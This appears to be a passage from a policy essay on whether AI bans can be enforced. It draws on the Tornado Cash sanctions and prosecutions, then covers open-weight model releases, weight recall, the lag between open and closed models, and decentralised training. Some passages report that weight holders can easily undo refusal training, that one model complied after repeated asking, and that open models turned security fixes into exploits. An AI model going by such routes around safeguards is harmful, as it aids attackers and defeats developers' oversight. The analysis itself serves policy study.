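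The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). It took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. The plaintiffs still wanted a judgment, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports, and in April the district court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Semenov himself remained on the list after the March decision, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

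### Who stopped using it

Because every deposit is public, researchers can measure what the sanctions did. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, a data firm's count of Ethereum deposits up to August 2026, found that nine in ten stopped within two months. Its figures for the four ether pools show how far use fell and then recovered:

| Quarter | Legal position | Deposits | Ether in the pools at the end |
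|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | Before the sanctions | 22,498 | 213,623 |
| October–December 2022 | Sanctions in force | 3,004 | 100,862 |
| January–March 2025 | Sanctions lifted on 21 March | 4,398 | 146,048 |
| April–June 2026 | No sanctions | 13,260 | 232,024 |

Other estimates of the drop range from 72 percent of weekly transactions (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) to 97 percent of daily transactions (Wu and Bear, *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, 2026). But people never stopped using Tornado Cash. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about $63 million in the first eight weeks of the sanctions. People could still reach the pools by typing commands after the official website was gone.

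The sanctions worked mainly through intermediaries with something to lose. Wallet makers disabled access or displayed warnings, and some exchanges blocked payments involving Tornado Cash. Seven of the ten biggest relayers quit permanently, according to Bitquery. Each departure also made the mixer less useful to the remaining users, because payments are easier to trace when fewer people use it.

Companies involved later in the payment process cooperated less. An Ethereum payment takes effect when a "builder" includes it in a block, a batch of transactions added to the record. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders produced about 79 percent of blocks. After the Treasury's court victory in August 2023, some large builders began refusing Tornado Cash payments, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. The economists consider the network's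 resistance to censorship fragile.

However, a user needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if willing builders produced just 1 percent of blocks, a payment would be delayed about 20 minutes on average, which a thief with millions to launder can tolerate. To block the payments completely, the Treasury would have needed every builder to refuse them. Yudkowsky called that kind of unanimity unworkable in 2006.

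Most of the users who left were not the ones the Treasury was worried about. Wu and Bear cite one estimate that about 70 percent of the mixer's volume before the sanctions was lawful, and another that attackers still used it in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025. In their own data, the share of depositors who got their money from large exchanges, which have compliance programmes, fell from about 14 percent to under 3 percent.

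Total use can therefore fall sharply while dangerous use falls much less. Suppose 70 of every 100 payments are lawful and 30 are criminal, and sanctions stop 95 percent of the lawful payments but only half of the criminal ones. The total falls from 100 to 18.5, but 15 of the remaining payments are criminal. The 95 percent and one-half figures are invented, but the evidence suggests that sanctions stop more of the lawful use than of the criminal use.

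The sanctions did hinder criminals, some of whom moved to other mixers that governments then sanctioned or seized. They may also have helped Railgun, a safer competing mixer that has checked deposits against lists of suspicious addresses since 2023. Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum grew from 13 percent in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether use of Tornado Cash recovered after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Bitquery found that deposits more than doubled in the following quarter, whereas Cristodaro and colleagues saw no substantial recovery by June 2025. Bitquery's count looks more reliable for Ethereum because Cristodaro and colleagues' figures are inconsistent with each other. They report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week there before the sanctions, which would total over 500,000 from January 2020 to August 2022, but their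 table lists only about 202,000 up to June 2025.

Tornado Cash received more deposits in July 2026 than in any previous month, though nearly two thirds were of the smallest size. About a third fewer people use it than before the sanctions, and the ten largest depositors supply twice the share of ether they did then. On 23 July, one hacker put $44 million through it in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

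### The cases against Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Pertsev within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he could not stop criminals from using programs that nobody controlled. The judges replied that he and his colleagues had chosen to build Tornado Cash without any barrier to abuse and were responsible for how it worked. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

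American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm stood trial alone in New York. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two, which carry up to 20 years each. By the time of the trial, prosecutors based the money-transmitting charge on a part of the statute that forbids transmitting money known to come from crime, not on the lack of a licence.

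Storm faces a retrial on the laundering and sanctions charges on 26 April 2027, according to *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* (Stone, 2026), which found no pardon for him as of 5 December 2026. The Fifth Circuit's ruling didn't end his case, because a person can still be prosecuted for helping criminals use a program that isn't under sanctions.

The two courts treated different things as criminal. The Dutch judges came close to punishing the design, because they held Pertsev responsible for what the pools did after he lost control of them. The American prosecutors said they were not charging Storm for writing code. They presented him as someone who helped run a website and a network of relayers, profited from TORN, and carried on although he knew hackers were using the service. Jurors don't give reasons, so we don't know which of these facts persuaded them. The trial judge had already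 ruled that a person can transmit money without controlling it, which removed the developers' most obvious defence.

Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of the kind on which Storm was convicted if the software was truly decentralised and its developers never held users' money. A later administration can reverse this policy, and Storm still faced a retrial despite it.

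Developers who keep a service running are easier to convict, and their service is easier to stop. The founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer, ran the server that coordinated its users' transactions. American and foreign authorities seized the project's servers in 2024, which shut down the mixing. Both founders later pleaded guilty and were sentenced to four and five years in prison.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

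A developer who only publishes a model's weights resembles a Tornado Cash developer with no relayers, token or website. American prosecutors would have trouble making the case they made against Storm, and the laws they used against him concern money anyway. To prosecute, they would need a new offence, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, or proof that the developer meant to help with a particular crime.

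The Dutch reasoning is more threatening to open-weight developers because they too choose to give up control, usually knowing that users can remove a model's safeguards. A prosecutor could argue that they could have hosted the model instead. Their best defense is that a mixer's whole purpose is to hide the origin of money, whereas most people use language models harmlessly.

An enforcer has a much better chance against AI than the Treasury had against Tornado Cash, because a leading model needs specialised chips even to run, and a government can control their supply. A Tornado Cash user needs only a laptop and a small fee, since Ethereum's computers run the mixer. The enforcer loses this advantage when a model is small enough to run on a home computer.

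In other respects, a downloaded model is harder to suppress than Tornado Cash. It works as well for one user as for a million, so scaring away most users doesn't weaken it for the rest. A user can run it without relayers, builders or even an internet connection. Private use also leaves no public record, so officials might not know whether a ban was working.

Deterrence should be more effective at preventing new AI models than at suppressing those already released. Tornado Cash's pools needed no further work after 2020, so arresting the developers could not shut the pools down. An AI project still needs researchers, investors and chip suppliers to build a more capable model, and most of them have as much to lose as the relayers who quit in August 2022.

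## Models whose weights are already public

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. For those twelve days, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own apps and paid interface, so the company could still have withdrawn it. Once the weights were public, anyone could download them from Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

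Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an earlier open model, Kimi K3, with much more training. The model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points on a general index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323.

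### What Moonshot removed before publishing

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material included.

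The cut roughly doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the published version still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7 percent. Moonshot's restraint therefore did little to hinder an attacker who wanted an open model for this kind of work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the published model on simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three networks and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw in June. Less than five months later, anyone with enough chips could run a model about as good at hacking, which officials had no way to switch off.

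Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, block requests with a classifier and ban customers. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but of these measures, only the training stays with the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the institute tested another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. British and American government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder.

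Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats before training small models. The models then resisted fairly long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but could still use it when a prompt included it. Moonshot's cuts are probably less durable. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on a finished model, so the cuts can only have affected the later training, and someone with enough computing power could train the material back in.

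### Whom a ban could still reach

A government that wanted to suppress Kimi K3.1 Pro could start with its developer, Moonshot. Before 4 November, the Chinese government could have stopped the release completely by ordering Moonshot to cancel it. The United States couldn't have given that order, but it has some influence over Moonshot's supply of chips, and in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia ones. Punishing Moonshot now might stop its next model but would do nothing about this one.

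The hosting site would be the next target. Hugging Face is an American company and could delete the model's page within minutes. The page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for loading the model directly from the site by name, and software that does this would stop working on any machine without a saved copy. The site could also block identical files by comparing their digital fingerprints, but people often compress a model's weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint.

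People can also share weights without any hosting site. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. If Hugging Face deleted a model, that would stop casual users and slow down others, who would have to find a copy they trusted.

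**Cloud firms** matter because few individuals own enough chips to hold a model this large, but many could rent them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 20 of Nvidia's H200s, a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, renting all 20 would cost $60 an hour.

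Some cloud firms run open models themselves and sell access to them. Epoch AI, a research group, lists versions of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 as available on the American services Fireworks and Together. A law could order such firms to drop a model overnight, and most would obey, much as most of Tornado Cash's big relayers quit. A firm that only rents out chips would find it harder to comply, because it normally doesn't look at what its customers run. To enforce a ban at these firms, a government would have to extend customer checks like those in SB 1047 from training models to running them.

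A ban would stop most businesses from using a model whose weights are public, even without inspections, because businesses are easy to find, have lawyers to advise them and have reputations to protect. But they are also the users least likely to misuse it.

**Private holders** are the last group and the hardest to reach. Suppose that 1,000 people have saved a copy, that a law orders them all to delete it, and that each does so with a probability of 99 percent. By the compliance formula from the argument about universal compliance, the chance that every copy disappears is:

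0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 percent

On average, ten copies would survive. For a 50 percent chance of removing every copy, each holder would need to have about a 99.93 percent probability of complying. The real odds are worse, because the ten who refuse can make new copies for anyone who wants one, and the people most eager to misuse the model have the most reason to refuse. The European Union's recall power would face the same problem.

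A recall could still reduce ordinary crime, since ten holders will probably commit fewer crimes than 1,000. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, the enforcer would have to rely on the remaining holders not having enough chips to run the model. That works for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less. A ban could still stop people from training and publishing those smaller models.

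### The House chairs' report

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to act before American businesses come to depend on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on 20 November. It found that Chinese models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The report attributed the models' spread to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models, and found no American open model that could compete at the same price and quality.

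The chairs examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so sanctions that only blocked payments to Chinese companies would not have affected them.

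The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. They also want the government to find out where Chinese models are running. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

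*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, if nothing changes, the chairs expect removing the Chinese models later to take years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to provide about $5 billion to remove it.

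The comparison probably exaggerates the cost. A carrier has to send engineers up masts to replace antennas, while Airbnb could load another model onto the same servers. Airbnb would still have to repeat its customisation and testing, which might take months for a complicated product. The comparison is better for tracking, because nobody can budget for removing a model from thousands of programs without knowing which programs contain it.

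The chairs' proposals would do little about the danger that a ban on AGI is meant to address. The chairs object mainly to the models being Chinese, and their remedy is to publish more American ones. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out eleven days after their report, is the kind of model they want. If someone used it for a cyberattack, Amazon could not recall it, just as Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro.

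### How far open models trail closed ones

A ban on training might bind only the leading American companies, because they are the ones an American court can reach. The best open-weight developers are Chinese, so the ban's value would then depend partly on how far they are behind the American companies.

Raschka measures how far open models trail closed ones by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open model with that score had its weights released. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights became public on 4 November, which put it 64 days behind. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Earlier models trailed by similar periods at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind.

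Epoch AI instead compared the best open model with the past record of closed ones for every day from January to late May 2026, and found an average lag of four months. This method favors open models because it counts them as caught up when the closed model's lead is small enough to be statistical noise. When Epoch AI required an open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

Both methods rely heavily on public tests, which developers can train for. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions.

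| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, five major open models at release | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

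Open models lag further behind the best models in existence than any of these estimates suggest, because companies don't release everything they build. This longer lag is the relevant one for a ban on training, since open developers would have to catch up with whatever the leading companies had in their laboratories on the day those companies stopped training.

### Whether followers would slow down without leaders

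If followers kept up their pace, stopping the leaders would delay a dangerous model by the length of the lag and no more. But part of the followers' pace comes from the leaders. Let *L* be the lag in months, *D* the number of months the leaders would have needed to reach a dangerous model, and *s* the followers' speed after they have caught up, as a fraction of the leaders' former speed. Followers take *L* months to reach the point where the leaders stopped and *D*/*s* months to cover the rest, so the ban gains:

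delay = *L* + *D* × (1/*s* − 1)

With a lag of four months, the results are:

| Followers' speed after catching up | Danger 6 months away | Danger 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 125% of the leaders' | 2.8 months | −0.8 months |
| 100% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 28 months |

The followers' speed matters far more than the lag when the danger is two years away. It matters less when the danger is close, because the followers have little new progress left to make and a slower pace delays them less. The negative figure in the first row would mean that the ban had brought the danger forward, for example because the leaders' researchers and investors had joined a faster competitor.

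There are good reasons to expect followers to slow down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on answers from the leaders' models. Only the first would let them overtake the leaders, and the newsletter argues that companies with more computing power are probably better at it because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers.

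Developers have copied AI advances quickly in the past. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built models that reason step by step within months of OpenAI's first one. In both cases, knowing that it was possible saved them from spending years on ideas that fail. Training on the answers of a leader's model may also cut the computing needed several-fold, though probably not by enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

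If the leaders stopped, followers could keep copying them until they caught up. After that, they would have to run their own experiments, including the ones that fail, with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. On this evidence, they seem likely to progress at well below 100 percent of the leaders' former speed, at least while export controls limit their supply of chips.

Moonshot would dispute this, because it attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own design changes. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had tightened their defences against others training on their models' answers. That is some evidence that Moonshot can progress without those answers, but the defences had been in place for only a few months. Moonshot could also still read about the leaders' products and research, and nobody has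 yet observed a follower working with no leader at all.

A ban on the leaders would therefore probably gain more than four months, and perhaps a few years. It would gain the most time if the same government also kept chips from the followers and persuaded the leaders' staff not to join them.

### The case for publishing weights

Delay also has drawbacks, and supporters of open weights think a ban would sacrifice benefits such as outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can look for faults that the model's developer missed or does not want to discuss. AISI warns that release is irreversible, but it uses open models for some of its safety research.

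Companies could give selected researchers access to closed models instead, but they would then choose who gets access and could end it. Open release avoids both problems. Researchers can answer many questions about how models work by studying a weaker model, though, so this advantage doesn't show that the most capable model has to be open.

Scrutiny also helps attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the updates containing the fixes had reached users. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they are at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one flaw and each repair has to reach millions of computers.

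Many people find concentration of power a stronger argument. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours because of a letter from one official. A business that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't face that risk, and the developer can't raise the price or retire the model. If AI becomes as important as its builders expect, letting three or four companies and their governments decide who may use it could be dangerous even if the AI itself is safe.

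Published weights only partly solve this. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies and train the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The supply of open models also depends on large companies, which can stop releasing them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 the company seemed to be backing away from that strategy. The House chairs add that China's government encourages open release to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

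People who accept Yudkowsky's premise that a single AI could kill everyone make the more basic reply that every new holder of the weights adds to the danger.

Competition lowers prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes very large cost reductions once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks. Those savings reach hospitals, schools and small firms that could not afford the leading models.

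Criminals can use open models too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model got less far. Cheap open models may also push leading developers to release new models sooner, because customers have less reason to pay for a model that a free one can match.

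A waiting period would preserve more of these benefits than a ban. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A law could guarantee that time by requiring developers to keep a new model's weights private for a set period after launch, such as six months. Under that rule, Moonshot would have published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in April 2027. In the meantime, companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and testers could look for abilities that should rule out publication. But China would have to impose the rule on Moonshot, and a delay wouldn't protect against dangers that defenders can't fix in time.

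## Training shared among many owners' computers

Since 2024, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and other groups have publicly trained models on many owners' computers, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far weaker than the leading ones. This kind of training could still make a ban harder to enforce, because most enforcement plans assume that dangerous training happens in a few places that inspectors can find.

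The sites used for the largest training runs are easy to notice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of these runs at well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use. OpenAI plans to expand one site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* compares to the world's biggest aluminium smelters. Such a site needs its own grid connection, a huge cooling system and billions of dollars' worth of chips, so utilities, builders and suppliers know about it.

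Developers normally keep training chips together because the chips have to update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. If the chips could update one another every half hour instead, they could be spread across many ordinary server rooms. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes one way of doing this and presents it as a direct attack on the concentration of computing power that makes AI governable.

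Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Courts can deal with that company as they would with any other. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. By that definition, no project was fully decentralised in mid-2025.

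### How scattered computers train one model

In the most common method, each participant keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately on a different part of the data. After a number of steps, the participants exchange the changes they have made to the weights and average them, so that all the copies match again:

new weights = old weights + average of the participants' changes

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Without further tricks, one full exchange between the computers would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in an ordinary training run would take 5,000 years.

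In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method that lets participants exchange updates less often. They found that participants could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Participants can also send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they did this for a model with 72 billion parameters. Out of every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending all of them at the usual 32 bits would have taken 146 times as much data:

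(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The participant saved whatever it had not sent and added it to the next round. Since exchanges happened only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. The chips computed for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre to reach the same quality.

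Full copies also need expensive machines. Each participant in the Covenant run had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Anyone could join, but few people could afford to. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model into slices, so that a participant needs only one older chip at about $1.25 an hour. But no participant can do anything alone, and the chips have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout training.

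The training that teaches a finished model to reason is easier to spread out. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and a smaller group of machines adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Computers anywhere can generate the attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using more than 800 machines, though Kryś and colleagues note that it seemed to perform worse than the model it started from.

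### The largest public runs

The table applies the usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, to four projects that trained models from scratch.

| Model and developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved; up to 14 at a time |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved |
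| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to all; at least 70 in total, up to 20 at a time |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 chips in five data centres |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest run of its kind so far, before the company moved on to training several models in parallel. Covenant-72B then overtook it and seems to be the largest completed run as of late 2026. It used about one twenty-first of the 10^25 operations at which the European rules and the Sanders–Casar moratorium apply. Covenant AI would have needed about 420 simultaneous participants instead of 20 to reach that threshold in the same time, even ignoring the loss of quality from adding participants.

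Shared training still uses far less compute than the leading companies do. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that about 160 chips trained Covenant-72B at any one time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that leading models such as xAI's Grok 4 used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest internet-trained models. Covenant-72B did not narrow that gap, because it falls within the range that Epoch AI used for the comparison. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

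Parameter counts can make a project sound more threatening than it is. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used roughly 1/700 of the compute. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on only four machines. These tests show that the software can handle large models, but not that anyone can gather enough computers to train one properly.

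A project can also be completely open without spreading its hardware among many owners. In September 2026 an organisation called Open Athena began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as the largest that outsiders could follow live. The run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times the Covenant total, and uses computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. A government that wanted to stop it would know whom to contact. Prime Intellect also chose a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

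### How far it could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest centralised runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years. Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralised runs would reach 10^25 operations in one year at 20-fold growth, or a little under two at fivefold.

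The record does not seem to have kept up with that trend in 2026. The largest runs in Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, so 20-fold growth would have brought the record close to 10^25 by now. Teutonic, a successor to the Covenant project, planned a trillion-parameter model for May, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The page for dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model with 10 billion parameters.

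Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will be the main obstacle, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save bandwidth. It expects them to have more trouble finding enough computers, and uses two older networks to estimate how many they might get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 100 days, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

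Neither comparison is very close. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a different kind of computation from training AI, so the Folding@home figure does not directly apply. Its volunteers also helped medical research and broke no law. A project that governments had banned would probably attract fewer people, and hardly any of the companies that own the best chips.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that the current pace could last three to six years. The arithmetic looks wrong, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about sixteen months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Correcting it would strengthen the article's main conclusion, that these networks will not catch up with the leading companies this decade, since they would run out of computers sooner.

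A network can make a ban harder to enforce even if it doesn't catch up. Barnett cites estimates of how fast training methods improve, which suggest that an ability that takes 10^25 operations today might take between 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 a year from now. A network like Covenant's can already reach the lower figure, and the higher one is about seven times what Covenant's network used. Epoch AI similarly warns that decentralised projects limit how small a model regulators can control by watching data centres.

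Researchers disagree about how much shared training undermines control of computing power in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if the methods keep scaling. It also cites Mueller, a sceptic, who argues that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. Kryś and colleagues reply in effect that scattered training needs just as many chips, so export controls still work. The Covenant run supports them for now, because its participants needed advanced data-centre chips. Chip registration, which MIRI's draft treaty would require, could cover those machines but would be much harder to apply to gaming computers.

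Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, could help train a model without handing the data over, and cheap, jointly owned models could keep a few companies from controlling AI. They suggest governments may not need to intervene if these models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve in the meantime.

### Whom the law could hold responsible

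Kryś and colleagues write that a network with no central coordinator would have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". The projects so far are easier to deal with because they recruit strangers and so have to advertise, and the more computers they need, the more widely they have to advertise. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, from the organisers of the Covenant run, gave the run's launch date and planned size and explained that a blockchain kept public, time-stamped records of contributions. Lidin and colleagues counted the participants from those records, which list account numbers instead of names.

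The organiser is the obvious defendant. One such organiser, Prime Intellect, has an office, customers and more than $150 million from investors including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). A court could order it to stop, as it could any other company. Under the EU's AI Act, an organiser that released its model in Europe would probably count as the provider, even if it owned none of the computers.

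Organisers also keep some central control over "decentralised" training. In the Covenant run, a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and selected which ones to include. Whoever runs the validator has far more influence over the result than someone who lends a few chips. The participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. A court could order Cloudflare to close those accounts, though the project could then look for another supplier.

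Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 gives some idea of what might happen if a court removed an organiser. Covenant had run its projects on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work in a currency called TAO. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied one of the main charges, that he could suspend payments to Covenant's projects, in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports that participants restarted the projects from the published code without a central operator.

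After Covenant AI left, an enforcer could have gone to Steeves to stop the payments if Dare was right, but stopping them would have been harder if Steeves was right. Either way, the restart suggests that an order against the organiser may not end a project whose code is public. But keeping a network running is easier than assembling a larger one, and the remaining participants still had much to do to carry out the trillion-parameter plan.

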